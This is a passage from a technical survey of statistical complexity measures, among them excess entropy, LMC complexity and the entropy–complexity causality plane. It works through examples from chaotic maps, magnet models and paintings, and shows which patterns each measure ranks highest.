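The score grows very slowly, because each further bit requires blocks twice as long. Reaching 100 bits would require blocks of nearly 10³⁰ symbols. No finite record can show the infinite value, because a record of n symbols contains at most n different blocks of any one length, so their measured entropy is at most log₂ n bits.

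The sequence has more structure than a lone 1 among a million zeros. All the odd positions hold a 1. Half of the remaining positions hold a 0, half of those still left hold a 1, and this continues at every scale. But every scale repeats the same step, so two replacement rules describe the pattern completely, even though its excess entropy is infinite.

### The chaotic side of the transition

On the chaotic side, complexity generally falls as randomness rises. The relation is easiest to calculate for the tent map, which replaces x with ax if x is below 1/2 and with a(1 − x) otherwise. For a between 1 and 2, the map's entropy rate is log₂ a.

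When a is just above 1, the values of x lie in many separate bands. The map visits the bands in a fixed order, although the position within each band is chaotic. As a increases, the bands merge in pairs. The mergers take place at a = √2, at the square root of √2, and so on down toward 1. At the point where 2ⁿ bands become half as many, the binary sequence is a cycle of 2ⁿ steps, with a fair coin flip at one step and fixed symbols at the others. One flip per lap gives an entropy rate h of 1/2ⁿ, and the position in the cycle gives an excess entropy of n bits, so

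E = −log₂ h.

At a = √2, the sequence alternates between a guaranteed 1 and a coin flip, so h is 0.5 and E is 1 bit. At a ≈ 1.00068, where 1,024 bands merge into 512, h is about 0.001 and E is 10 bits. Each halving of h adds one bit to E, so E grows without limit as h approaches zero.

This formula holds only at the mergers. Feldman and colleagues calculated 1,200 points for the tent map and found an irregular curve that follows the formula's overall shape. The logistic map doesn't produce a single curve, because values of r with the same entropy rate can have quite different excess entropies.

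### No universal curve

The results for period doubling raised hopes that one curve might relate complexity to entropy in many kinds of systems. Physicists had seen something similar near phase transitions, where measurements on very different materials fall on one curve after rescaling. Feldman and colleagues varied the settings for each family of systems in their survey and plotted excess entropy against entropy rate, but they found no common curve.

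| Family | What they varied | Where excess entropy is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic map | r | At zero entropy, without limit |
| Tent map | a | Toward zero entropy, without limit |
| Row of magnets that tend to point in opposite directions | Couplings, temperature and outside field | At zero entropy, 2 bits |
| Grid of such magnets | Couplings and temperature | At low entropy, more than 3 bits |
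| Grid of magnets that tend to point the same way | Temperature | At 0.57 bits of entropy per site, about 0.41 bits |
| Cellular automata with five-cell neighborhoods | The rule | At low entropy, with an upper edge that falls as entropy rises |
| Random processes with two symbols of memory | Transition probabilities | Toward zero entropy, up to 2 bits |
| Five-state machines with fair branchings | The arrangement of states | At entropy rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, 2.32 bits |

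Only the grid of magnets that tend to point the same way has the peak that the edge-of-chaos idea suggests. That peak is only 0.41 bits, compared with 3 bits for a frozen checkerboard pattern in the other grid. The comparison is rough because excess entropy has several versions in two dimensions, and the two figures may use different ones.

The highest scores in the grid of opposing magnets arise by chance as the grid cools. When a magnet's couplings to its nearest and next-nearest neighbors are about equally strong, the grid can freeze into strips of different ordered patterns, because the boundaries between them add no energy. The score depends on the number and widths of the strips. Feldman and colleagues take the scores well above 3 bits as a sign of very complex spatial structure. But these could equally be high scores that are quick to produce, since nothing selected the widths of the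 strips.

The shape of the plot also depends on how researchers sample a family of processes. Every row of magnets in the survey is mathematically a random process in which the probability of each symbol depends on the previous two. When Feldman and colleagues drew 100,000 examples by varying physical quantities such as temperature, the points formed a shape like a bat's cape, with tips at zero entropy for patterns of period 1, 2, 3 and 4. When they drew another 100,000 by choosing transition probabilities at random, the tips disappeared. A peak or gap in such a plot can therefore come from the choice of parameters rather than from a general fact about complexity.

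### Random sources with infinite statistical complexity

Noisy processes can also have infinite statistical complexity without fine tuning. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) studies hidden Markov chains, which are common models in speech recognition and biology. A hidden Markov chain moves at random between a few states and emits symbols that do not fully reveal its current state.

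In one example, an observer watches the process in which each symbol copies its predecessor nine times in ten, but through an instrument that misreads each symbol one time in ten. The source needs only one bit of memory, to store its current symbol. The observer never knows that symbol for certain and must track a probability instead.

After a single reading of 1, the probability that the true symbol is 1 is 0.9. After three readings, it is 0.985 for 111, 0.939 for 011, 0.840 for 101 and 0.549 for 001. Looking one reading further back splits each of these values into two, and the splitting continues without end. No two infinite pasts give the same probability, and different probabilities give different predictions for the next reading, so every past is its own causal state. There are uncountably many, so statistical complexity is infinite.

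Excess entropy stays small for the same process. The past affects future readings only through the current true symbol, which is one bit, so the past and future can share at most one bit. In general, the excess entropy of a hidden Markov chain with N states is at most log₂ N. The actual value here is about 0.28 bits, and an ideal predictor of the faulty readings needs unlimited memory to gain that much information about the future.

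According to Jurgens and Crutchfield, an infinite set of probabilities is typical of hidden Markov chains, but it does not always mean that the process is hard to predict. They describe a two-state chain whose output is a sequence of fair coin flips, even though its observer keeps track of infinitely many probabilities, arranged in a fractal called a Cantor set. All the probabilities lead to the same prediction, so they merge into a single causal state.

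Jurgens and Crutchfield compare processes with infinite scores by how fast the memory a predictor needs grows as it stores its probabilities more precisely. If the predictor rounds them to steps of size ε, the memory is finite and grows roughly as d log₂(1/ε), where d is called the statistical complexity dimension. This dimension is zero if the process has finitely many causal states, and at most N − 1 if a chain with N states generates the process.

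With two hidden states, if the ranges of probabilities reached after different symbols do not overlap, d is the entropy rate divided by the average number of binary digits by which each reading shrinks small differences between probabilities. If the ranges overlap, this formula gives only an upper bound. They do not overlap in the example, because a reading of 1 always leaves the probability above 1/2 and a reading of 0 always leaves it below. The faulty readings have an entropy rate of 0.77 bits and shrink differences by an average of 2.26 binary digits, so d is about 0.34. Each additional binary digit of precision therefore requires about a third of a bit of memory.

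The new measure still jumps when a process changes slightly. Jurgens and Crutchfield examine a family of chains with three states and three symbols. At one setting, all the symbols are equally likely at every step, so the output is like rolls of a fair three-sided die and d is zero. Close to that setting, the process is still almost pure noise, but slight differences between the symbols can produce uncountably many causal states and bring d close to 2, the highest possible value for three hidden states. They recommend also looking at the size of the region the probabilities occupy, which is very small in these cases.

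### Ranking outcomes with infinite scores

A measure used as a goal has to rank outcomes, and infinite scores make this difficult. Statistical complexity is infinite for both the period-doubling sequence and the faulty readings, so two independent copies of either one score no higher than a single copy. The dimension d ranks some infinite processes, but it is zero for every process with finitely many causal states, so a constant sequence ties with a cycle of a billion steps.

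Excess entropy at least distinguishes the period-doubling sequence, which has an infinite score, from the faulty readings, which have 0.28 bits. But it cannot distinguish the sequence from versions of it diluted with random symbols. Inserting one fair coin flip after every symbol raises the entropy rate to 0.5 bits per symbol, and inserting 99 raises it to 0.99, but the excess entropy remains infinite in both cases.

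Comparing how fast the scores grow with block length L would avoid some of these ties. For the period-doubling sequence, the estimate grows as log₂(1.5L). But the estimate for two copies that start at independent random positions grows twice as fast, so copying again raises the score.

Another option is to limit the number of causal states. This rules out the period-doubling sequence, which has infinitely many, but the longest cycle allowed then gets the top score again, even if it is all 0s except for a single 1.

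## Entropy times disequilibrium: the López-Ruiz–Mancini–Calbet measure

Excess entropy and statistical complexity have no maximum unless the memory or the number of states is limited. LMC complexity, which Ricardo López-Ruiz, Héctor Mancini and Xavier Calbet proposed in 1995, has a maximum for any number of states, and this maximum approaches a fixed value as the number grows. LMC complexity also needs less information. Its only input is the probability of each state a system can be in, so the order of events and the arrangement of parts don't affect it unless the states themselves include them.

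### Computing the score

For a system with N possible states, LMC complexity is

C = H · D,

where H is the Shannon entropy of the probabilities and D is the disequilibrium, their squared distance from the uniform distribution:

D = Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)² = Σ pᵢ² − 1/N.

Users usually divide H by log N so that it runs from 0 to 1. The scores below follow this convention except where they are in bits.

A perfect crystal is almost certain to be in one particular arrangement, while an isolated ideal gas is equally likely to be in any of its states. With only four states, the calculation looks like this:

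| Probabilities | H | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Ideal gas: 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In between: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.094 | 0.082 |

The gas has the highest entropy and the crystal has the highest disequilibrium, but the product of the two quantities is zero for both systems. With two states, the product reaches its maximum of 0.153 for a coin that lands on one side about 88 percent of the time. *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* gives about 89 percent.

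### The highest-scoring distribution

For a given entropy, the distribution with the highest C is the one with the highest D. In a 2010 book chapter, also titled *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, López-Ruiz and colleagues find this distribution with Lagrange multipliers, a method for maximizing a quantity under constraints. Every probability f has to satisfy f + α ln f + β = 0, where α and β are constants. This equation has at most two solutions, so the probabilities can take at most two values. At the maximum, one state has the larger value and all the others share the rest equally. In *Extremum complexity in the monodimensional ideal gas* (2008), Calbet and López-Ruiz call the first state the "king" and the others the "people".

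It remains to find the best probability p for the king. Each of the other states has a probability of (1 − p)/(N − 1). When N is large, the squares of these small probabilities add up to almost nothing, so D approaches p². The entropy has two parts. One is the uncertainty about whether the king occurs, which is at most 1 bit. The other is the uncertainty about which of the remaining states occurs, which is (1 − p) log(N − 1). After division by log N, the first part vanishes and the second approaches 1 − p. Therefore

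C → p²(1 − p).

The slope of this curve, 2p − 3p², is zero at p = 2/3, where C = 4/27, or about 0.148. Anteneodo and Plastino found this optimum in 1996, in the first study of the measure's general properties. In smaller systems, the maximum C is higher and occurs at a higher p, the probability of the dominant state. With ten states, the maximum is 0.227 at p = 0.76, and with a million states it is 0.169 at p = 0.68.

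The measure is highest for a distribution that produces one fixed configuration two-thirds of the time and uniform noise otherwise. For million-bit strings, a program could roll a die and print a million zeros on 1 to 4, or a million fair coin flips on 5 or 6. This program takes only a few lines and scores almost exactly 4/27, yet it produces only the two kinds of string that a complexity measure is supposed to score low. Replacing the zeros with the text of a book would not change the score, because the formula uses the fixed string's probability and not its contents.

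A source that wrote a different English text each time would score close to zero. D can never exceed the largest probability in the list, so if no text has a probability above one in a trillion, C is below one in a trillion too. A source can therefore score high only if it repeats at least one outcome often.

### What happens as a system grows

Feldman and Crutchfield examined how LMC complexity depends on system size. Entropy grows in proportion to size for large systems, but disequilibrium cannot. The square of a probability is never larger than the probability itself, so the squares add up to at most 1, and D is at most 1 − 1/N.

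For most processes, D shrinks toward zero as records get longer. The sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that two independent runs produce exactly the same record. In the process where each symbol copies its predecessor nine times in ten, two runs that have matched so far match on the next symbol with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so each added symbol cuts the chance of a complete match by 18 percent. For records of 100 symbols, that chance is about 1.5 in a billion. The entropy is then 47 bits, but its product with D is only 0.00000007 bits.

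Feldman and Crutchfield prove that D declines exponentially for every regular Markov chain. These are processes with finite memory in which, after some number of steps, any state can follow any other. They include every row of magnets whose interactions have finite range and strength. Feldman and Crutchfield find it counterintuitive that all such rows score zero in the limit, since the rows' structure changes considerably with temperature.

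Independent coins, which have no structure at all, score above zero when there are only a few of them. For L coins that each land heads with probability p, the unnormalized score is

C = L · H · [(p² + (1 − p)²)^L − 2^(−L)],

where H is the entropy of one coin. With coins that land heads nine times in ten, one coin scores 0.15 bits, three score 0.60 and six score 0.81. Twelve coins score only 0.52, and a hundred score about 0.0000001. Feldman and Crutchfield think that if such coins don't score zero, six of them should at least score twice as much as three. LMC complexity fails that test too.

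The scores of regular Markov chains vanish as the system grows, while the top score of 4/27 persists, because no such chain can produce the highest-scoring distribution. In an infinitely large system, that distribution gives one infinitely long sequence a probability of 2/3 and treats all others alike. A process that depends only on the last few symbols cannot do this. The program with the die can, because it rolls once and keeps the result forever. If it had even a small fixed chance of rolling again at each step, long runs of zeros would become exponentially rare and its score would vanish too.

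Feldman and Crutchfield also tried to repair the measure by replacing D with a distance that grows with the system. They chose relative entropy, Σ p log₂(p/(1/N)), which for L binary symbols equals L minus the entropy of the block. For long sequences, the block entropy is about Lh, where h is the entropy rate, so the relative entropy is about L(1 − h). Dividing their product by L² gives h(1 − h).

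This repair removes the problem with size, but the repaired measure depends only on how random the process is. It is the simple product from the first section, which a coin with an 11 percent chance of heads maximizes. Feldman and Crutchfield call such a measure "over-universal". For example, a collection of magnets that don't interact can have the same score as one at the boundary between order and disorder, where distant magnets influence each other. The original measure has the same weakness close to the uniform distribution, because D is nearly proportional there to the gap between the entropy and its maximum.

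Another problem is that, for sequences of any fixed period, the normalized LMC score goes to zero as the blocks get longer. Feldman and Crutchfield consider a measure too blunt to detect structure if it treats all periodic sequences alike.

### The Shiner–Davison–Landsberg measure

In 1999, John Shiner, Matt Davison and Peter Landsberg proposed defining complexity directly from disorder, using the family Δ^α(1 − Δ)^β from the first section, where Δ is entropy divided by its maximum. For large N, the highest LMC score at each normalized entropy H is H(1 − H)², the member of this family with α = 1 and β = 2. It peaks at H = 1/3, where the most probable state has probability 2/3.

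Besides over-universality, Crutchfield and colleagues' comment
 criticizes the maximum entropy used to define Δ, which Shiner and his coauthors take to be the entropy at equilibrium. Every system at equilibrium then has Δ = 1 and zero complexity, including the Ising model at any temperature, liquid crystals, and the intricate structures that soap-like molecules form. Conversely, magnets that do not interact have a complexity above zero if an outside energy source pushes more of them than usual into their higher-energy state, even though they remain completely uncorrelated. Crutchfield and colleagues conclude that distance from equilibrium indicates little about structure.

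Shiner, Davison and Landsberg answered in *Response to Comments on "Simple Measure for Complexity"* (2000) that a system can have several maximum entropies, and that the appropriate one depends on the question. With a different maximum, equilibrium systems need not score zero. This meets the objection about equilibrium, but the measure remains over-universal, because systems with the same Δ still get the same score for any given choice of maximum. A later paper, *Comment on the Shiner-Davison-Landsberg Measure*, agrees that the measure is over-universal, adds that its dependence on temperature is trivial, and proposes a modification.

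*LMC and SDL Complexity Measures* suggests that choosing the exponents on order and disorder to suit each problem could answer the objection about complex equilibrium systems. But Sole and Luque, in *Statistical Measures of Complexity for Strongly Interacting Systems*, show that such a fit would mean little, because infinitely many pairs of exponents put the peak wherever the user already believes complexity is greatest.

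### Tests on physical models

Solé and Luque also tested LMC complexity on systems whose transitions are well understood. For an Ising model of 40 by 40 magnets, they first calculated it from only the probabilities of a single magnet pointing up or down. The score peaked at the transition temperature but dropped to almost zero just above it, because up and down became equally common, even though neighboring magnets were still correlated. Using the joint probabilities of neighboring pairs kept the peak in place and made the decline more gradual.

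The method failed on random Boolean networks, in which each unit is 0 or 1 and updates by a randomly drawn rule that depends on a few randomly chosen units. Sole and Luque used 250 units with three inputs each and varied the share of 1s in the rules. In theory, the transition from chaotic to ordered behavior occurs at a share of 0.79, but both the single-unit and the paired LMC scores peaked at about 0.69. The share of 1s largely determines how often units are on, and so drives both entropy and disequilibrium regardless of the correlations.

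Sole and Luque propose measuring the distance to independence instead. For two units, this is the sum of (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)², where pᵢⱼ is the probability of a pair of values and pᵢpⱼ is the probability that pair would have if the units were independent. The sum is zero for independent coins with any bias, and it peaked at the correct transition in both models. It would still be a poor target, because two fair coins that always show the same side reach its maximum of 1/4.

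More recently, *Failure of LMC statistical complexity in identifying structural order* (Zamora, 2025) tested the measure on a simulated 15 by 15 grid of arrows that can point in any direction and tend to align with their neighbors. Starting from random directions at a low temperature, the arrows formed swirls called vortices, which lasted for thousands of steps before the grid became almost uniform. Zamora calculated the LMC score from the distribution of directions at each step. The score rose during the first 200 steps as the vortices formed, then rose sharply again after step 4,300 as they disappeared. It peaked at step 7,500, when nearly all the arrows were aligned.

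This was a single run, which Zamora chose because it showed several distinct situations, and he notes that the curve varies between runs. But the failure has a more general cause, which is that a distribution of directions doesn't record where the arrows are. Moving them to random places on the grid would destroy the vortices without changing the score. Zamora thinks the rate at which C changes is more informative than C itself, although the rate, too, rises both when structure forms and when it disappears.

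He also objects that dividing by a system's maximum entropy makes scores comparable only between states of the same system. This would conflict with the 1995 paper, in which López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet ask that any two measurements of complexity be comparable.

### Scale, units and the exponential version

López-Ruiz and colleagues accept that the score depends on how someone describes a system, and think this is unavoidable for any measure of complexity. Their example is a computer chip, which is a tangle of electronic elements under a microscope but a black box with a neat row of pins to someone holding it. Each scale has its own set of states and therefore its own score. Similarly, a record of independent flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten scores 0.15 if the states are single flips, and 0.20 if they are pairs of flips. Some dependence on scale is reasonable, as in the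 chip example, but it means that someone trying to raise the score can also adjust the scale.

The straightforward extension to continuous quantities such as length replaces the sums with integrals, which makes the measure depend on units as well. For a bell curve, the 2010 chapter finds that the result depends on the width and is highest at about 0.66. A bell curve with a width of 0.66 meters therefore scores 0.43, while the same curve measured in centimeters scores 0.024.

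*Features of the Extension of a Statistical Measure of Complexity* (Catalán, Garay and López-Ruiz, 2002) examines how to extend the measure to continuous distributions. Its version multiplies D by e^H instead of H, and defines D as the integral of the squared density. Changing the units multiplies one factor and divides the other by the same number, which leaves the product unchanged, so every normal distribution has a complexity of √(e/2), about 1.17, whatever its width.

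Plastino and Wedemann (2025), in *Possible dynamical paths towards the constrained optimization*, recommend a discrete form of this version, e^H · Σp², because it avoids two oddities of the original. In the original, a fair coin and a two-headed coin each score zero, but together, as one system, they score 0.125. Adding "lands on its edge" as a third outcome with probability zero also raises the fair coin's score to 0.105. In the new version, all of these cases score 1, the lowest possible value. Plastino and Wedemann interpret the score as a measure of how unevenly probability is spread over the states with nonzero probability.

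That interpretation is clear, but unevenness is still different from structure. A single coin that lands heads nine times in ten scores 1.135. The scores of independent systems multiply, so a thousand such coins score about 10⁵⁵. Taking the logarithm would make the scores add instead, but adding copies would still raise the total. The new version also has no upper limit as the number of states grows. For a given number of states, the distribution that maximizes it still has one dominant state, though a less probable one than under the original measure. With a million states, a distribution whose dominant state has a probability of 0.16 scores about 4,400.

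### Why people still use it

According to Plastino and Wedemann, the 1995 paper has more than a thousand citations. *Statistical complexity without explicit reference to underlying probabilities* (2018) describes the proposal as "a great leap forward". López-Ruiz and colleagues consider the measure's main advantages to be its generality and ease of calculation. They list applications to gases, rivers, DNA, earthquakes, atoms and the electrical activity of the brain during epileptic seizures. Plastino and Wedemann add work on quantum chemistry, music and planetary systems.

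In one of the original tests, López-Ruiz and colleagues followed the logistic map as r approached about 3.8284, where chaos gives way to a cycle of three steps. Just below that value, the map almost repeats the cycle for long stretches, interrupted by irregular bursts that become rarer as r gets closer. LMC complexity rose quickly during this approach and fell sharply to zero once the cycle was perfect. Just before the transition, the sequence resembles the distribution that maximizes the measure, with a few patterns most of the time and many different ones during the bursts. LMC complexity is therefore well suited to detecting this kind of transition, though it misses others.

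The physicist Mark Perakh defends the measure on practical grounds. In *Defining Complexity*, a 2004 commentary, he accepts most of Feldman and Crutchfield's analysis but doubts that the shortcomings are serious. He argues that no definition of complexity suits every situation and that only applications can show how useful a simple one is. He also writes that LMC complexity still grows with a system's size, though not in proportion. The coins above are a counterexample, since their score falls after the sixth coin.

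Perakh suggests that a different distance from uniformity might keep Feldman and Crutchfield's corrected measure from depending on entropy alone. He proposes the second-order Rényi divergence, which for L binary symbols is L + log₂ Σp². The score then depends on more than the entropy rate, but in long records it is still the same for independent flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and for a process that copies its last symbol nine times in ten. Only the second has any correlations, but the two have equal entropy rates, and Σp² shrinks by the same factor of 0.82 per symbol for both.

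Plastino and Wedemann think LMC measures have had successes but say the reasons are still poorly understood. They suggest that these measures may be "shadows" of more elaborate ones that would also take into account structures specific to each system.

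## The complexity–entropy causality plane and what it ranks highest

Calculating LMC complexity requires a list of states and their probabilities, which a record of prices or temperatures doesn't include. In 2002 Christoph Bandt and Bernd Pompe suggested taking a few successive values at a time and keeping only their rank order. Each possible order, called an ordinal pattern, then counts as a state. Osvaldo Rosso and others later multiplied the entropy of these patterns by a measure of how far their distribution is from uniform, and plotted the product against the entropy in a diagram they called the complexity–entropy causality plane. "Causality" is in the name because the patterns respect the order of events in time.

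The plane resembles Feldman and colleagues' diagrams of excess entropy against entropy rate, but its vertical axis depends only on how often each short pattern occurs.

### From a series to a point

Take the series 3, 5, 8, 6, 7, 9, 2, 4 and slide a window of three values along it, one step at a time:

| Window | Ordinal pattern |
|---|---|
| 3, 5, 8 | low, middle, high |
| 5, 8, 6 | low, high, middle |
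| 8, 6, 7 | high, low, middle |
| 6, 7, 9 | low, middle, high |
| 7, 9, 2 | middle, high, low |
| 9, 2, 4 | high, low, middle |

Three values can form six patterns. Here two patterns have a frequency of 1/3, two have 1/6 and two never occur. The Shannon entropy of these frequencies is 1.918 bits. Dividing by the maximum, log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, gives a normalized permutation entropy H of 0.742.

The distance from uniformity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

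D = S((P + U)/2) − S(P)/2 − S(U)/2,

where S is Shannon entropy, P the observed distribution and U the uniform one. Averaging P and U gives the probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/12, with an entropy of 2.459 bits. So D = 2.459 − 0.959 − 1.292 = 0.208. The largest possible value, for a series that shows only one pattern, is 0.655, and the ratio of the two is 0.317. The complexity is the product of the two normalized numbers, C = 0.742 × 0.317 = 0.235, and the series becomes the point (0.742, 0.235).

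Only the ranks matter, so replacing the 9 with 900 would not move the point. The plane needs windows of at least three values to be useful. Windows of two have only one free probability, so the entropy already determines the complexity, as Silbernagel and Weiss (2025) point out in *The Joint Asymptotic Distribution of Entropy and Complexity*.

### The two bounding curves

With longer windows, series with the same entropy can differ in complexity. Silbernagel and Weiss credit Martin, Plastino and Rosso (2006) with computing the two curves that give the lowest and highest complexity possible at each entropy. On the lower curve, one pattern dominates and all the others are equally common. On the upper curve, some patterns never occur and the rest are equally common, except that one of them may be rarer.

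LMC complexity ranks these distributions in the opposite order. It favors a single dominant state, and *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* finds that distributions with missing states have the lowest score at a given entropy. The squared distance depends mostly on the largest probability, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence depends more on patterns that never occur. The distribution that maximizes LMC complexity, with one state at about 2/3, therefore lies on the bottom edge of the causality plane.

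The highest point on the upper curve depends on the window length:

| Window length | Possible patterns | Patterns in use at the maximum | Highest complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 0.354 |
| 5 | 120 | 19 | 0.425 |
| 6 | 720 | 74 | 0.497 |

For windows of six values, the highest-scoring series contains only about a tenth of the possible patterns, each equally often. The maximum score rises toward 1 as the window gets longer, so scores from different window lengths aren't comparable.

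### Chaos near the ceiling, noise in the corner

Rosso and his coauthors introduced the plane in 2007 to tell chaos from noise, which can look alike. According to *Exploring Complexity Measures for Analysis of Solar Wind Structures and Streams* (2025), they showed that chaotic, random and periodic series fall in different areas of the plane. *Morphological complexity of NGC 628* (2026), a study of galaxy images, describes the plane as separating chaotic systems, such as the logistic map, from random processes, including white noise, colored noise and fractional Brownian motion (a random walk with long memory).

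Windows of three values are short enough to check this by hand. White noise makes all six patterns equally likely, so it sits at the corner (1, 0). In a random walk with symmetric steps, a quarter of the windows rise throughout, a quarter fall throughout, and each of the other four patterns has probability 1/8. This puts the walk at (0.967, 0.031).

The logistic map at r = 4 never falls twice in a row, because it falls only from values above 3/4 and always lands below 3/4, where the next step is a rise. The decreasing pattern is therefore missing, and the other five patterns have probabilities of 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15. The map has an entropy of 0.831 and a complexity of 0.166, close to the maximum of 0.174 at that entropy. Missing patterns raise a chaotic series toward the upper curve, and Rosso, Carpi and colleagues (2011) devoted much of a later paper, *Causality and the Entropy-Complexity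 Plane*, to them.

Measurement noise fills in the missing patterns. *Characterization of Vehicle Behavior with Information Theory* (2015) reports that the logistic map moves toward the position of pure noise as the added noise gets stronger, but stays close to the upper curve on the way. *Noise Effects on Ordinal Pattern Statistics via Majorization* (2026) derives a zone of the plane where the noisy version of a given series can lie. Researchers can also use this result in reverse to work out where the clean series could have been.

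The plane can also miss dependence entirely. Silbernagel and Weiss note that in a stationary Gaussian series, all patterns of length three are equally likely whenever the correlations over one step and two steps are equal. One example is a series made by adding to each random number half of the previous one and all of the one before that. Each value then has a correlation of 0.44 with both of its predecessors, but with windows of three the series occupies exactly the same point on the plane as white noise. Longer windows can reveal the difference.

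### A counter wins

With windows of three, the repeating series 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 has the highest possible complexity. Its windows cycle through three different patterns, 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2. Each makes up a third of the total, and the other three possible patterns never occur.

A time series cannot produce every distribution on the upper curve, because neighboring windows overlap. A window of three values covers two steps, and its second step is the first step of the next window. Peaks and troughs have to alternate, so in a long series, windows with a peak in the middle must be as common as windows with a trough. The counter meets this condition. Of the 20 ways to choose three patterns, only the 8 with one peak, one trough and one steady rise or fall meet it.

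Longer windows need longer cycles to reach the maximum score. For windows of four, repeating the sequence 1, 2, 4, 6, 5, 3 produces six different patterns and reaches the maximum of 0.354. For windows of six, repeating one random ordering of the numbers from 1 to 74 should score within about 1 percent of the maximum, even though a few patterns will coincide by chance. Unlike statistical complexity, this measure does not keep rising as cycles get longer, and a cycle that ran through all 720 patterns equally often would score zero.

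The series with the highest complexity do not balance order and disorder. The repeated 1, 2, 3, for example, contains no disorder, and its entropy of 0.613 comes entirely from the three positions in the cycle. *Revealing stimulus-dependent dynamics through statistical complexity* (2025), which applies the measure to the activity of neurons, says that systems with a balance between order and disorder have the maximum complexity, but this describes only the formula's two factors.

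A series can also score well by alternating between two things that each score zero. The following example is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose a series rises steadily for long stretches that make up three quarters of its length, and consists of white noise for the rest. All windows on the ramp show the rising pattern, and the noise divides its quarter equally among all six. The rising pattern then has a probability of 0.75 + 0.25/6 = 0.792 and each of the others 0.042. The few windows that straddle a boundary make no difference if the stretches are long. This gives H = 0.473 and C = 0.220, three quarters of the maximum and well above the logistic map:

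| Series, with windows of three | Entropy | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 repeated | 0.613 | 0.291 |
| Slow wave, half rising and half falling | 0.387 | 0.271 |
| Ramp three quarters of the time, noise otherwise | 0.473 | 0.220 |
| Logistic map at r = 4 | 0.831 | 0.166 |
| Random walk | 0.967 | 0.031 |
| White noise | 1 | 0 |
| Steady ramp | 0 | 0 |

The two coordinates together still distinguish the ramp from the chaotic map, because the ramp lies exactly on the lower curve and the map lies near the upper one. A search for the highest complexity would discard this information. Longer windows also help. With windows of six, the best mixture of ramp and noise scores only about 0.20, against a maximum of 0.497.

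Joining copies of a long series end to end barely changes its pattern frequencies, so its score stays about the same. This is an advantage over measures whose scores add up across copies, though it is odd for a measure that ranks a purely repetitive series highest.

### Minimalism above Impressionism

The largest ranking in this literature is of paintings. In *History of art paintings through the lens of entropy and complexity*, Sigaki, Perc and Ribeiro (2018) converted 137,364 images from the online encyclopedia WikiArt to grayscale and used windows of two by two pixels, which can form 24 patterns. They then averaged the scores within each of the 92 styles that had more than 100 images.

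Minimalism, Hard Edge Painting and Color Field Painting are among the styles with the highest complexity and the lowest entropy. Impressionism, Pointillism and Fauvism are among those with the lowest complexity and the highest entropy. *ordpy* (2021), which presents software for these calculations, finds the same contrast between individual works. A painting of squares by Ad Reinhardt has high complexity, and one of Jackson Pollock's drip paintings has low complexity.

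Sigaki and colleagues describe the top styles as marked by simple design elements with abrupt changes of color. They are unlikely to consider these the most complex paintings in any ordinary sense, and they mostly don't rely on that reading. They use the plane as a scale between two ways of painting that the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin distinguished, "linear" works with clear outlines and "painterly" ones with blurred contours. The plane indicates that contrast fairly well. Art from before the rise of modern art, modern art, and art since about 1950 fall in three separate regions, and the art since 1950 is the most regular. Using only entropy and complexity, a program correctly guessed a painting's style among 20 styles 18 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for uniform guessing.

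The high scores of flat paintings probably come partly from how the method treats ties. When two pixels are equally bright, Sigaki and colleagues rank them in order of appearance. A block of four identical pixels therefore gets the same pattern as a block whose pixels get brighter from first to last, so a large area of one color acts like the ramp in the example above. Pixel noise elsewhere in the image can add the other patterns. By the same calculation with 24 patterns, an image that is 70 percent one flat color and 30 percent random pixels scores about 0.22, although each part alone would score zero.

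Tarozo, Pessa and colleagues (2025), in *Two-by-two ordinal patterns in art paintings*, went back to the same images and counted ties as patterns in their own right, which raises the number of patterns from 24 to 75. They compared how well different summaries predict a painting's style:

| Information given to the program | Share of styles guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Entropy and complexity only | about 0.19 |
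| 24 patterns, ties broken at random | about 0.19 |
| 24 patterns, ties broken by position | 0.25 |
| 75 patterns, ties counted separately | 0.28 |

Breaking ties at random removes much of the information about style in the 24 patterns, so a good part of that information comes from equal pixels. The block of four identical pixels alone accounts for 12 percent of the full set's accuracy. The tie rule can even move an image from one end of the plane to the other, as with a blank canvas, which counts as perfect order if ties are broken by position and perfect noise if they are broken at random.

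Tarozo and colleagues also tested the effect of resolution, using a scan of Georges Seurat's *Grande Jatte* at 30,000 by 19,970 pixels. When sampled coarsely, the painting had no blocks of four equal pixels. At full resolution, where single brushstrokes become small areas of even color, 0.24 percent of the blocks had four equal pixels. The main features of the distribution stayed fairly stable, so the effect of resolution is more a reason for care with individual works than an objection to the averages.

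### The Game of Life under three encodings

Conway's Game of Life seems a better test, since people have long considered it complex. It is a grid of live and dead cells that update by a simple rule, and it can in principle carry out any computation. In *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane*, Astore, Frery and colleagues (2026) ran it for 10,000 generations on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, starting from a random state.

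Ordinal patterns need a one-dimensional series of numbers, so they first had to flatten each grid. They followed a Hilbert curve, a winding path that visits every cell and tends to keep neighbors close together. They then cut the path into blocks of 8, 16 or 32 cells, read each block as a binary number, and counted patterns in windows of five or six numbers. Starting with half the cells alive, the grids settled at these values for windows of six:

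| Cells per number | Entropy | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.281 | 0.231 |
| 16 | 0.407 | 0.304 |
| 32 | 0.577 | 0.351 |

The complexity of the same kind of grid rises by half when the blocks are four times longer. Astore and colleagues think that longer blocks capture more of the spatial structure, but ties between equal numbers could explain at least part of the difference. A settled Life grid is mostly empty, and every block of dead cells becomes the number 0. Astore and colleagues rank equal numbers by position, so a run of empty blocks counts as a rising pattern. Short blocks are empty more often than long ones, which would lower both the entropy and the complexity. Counting ties separately, as Tarozo and colleagues did, would help show whether they explain the difference.

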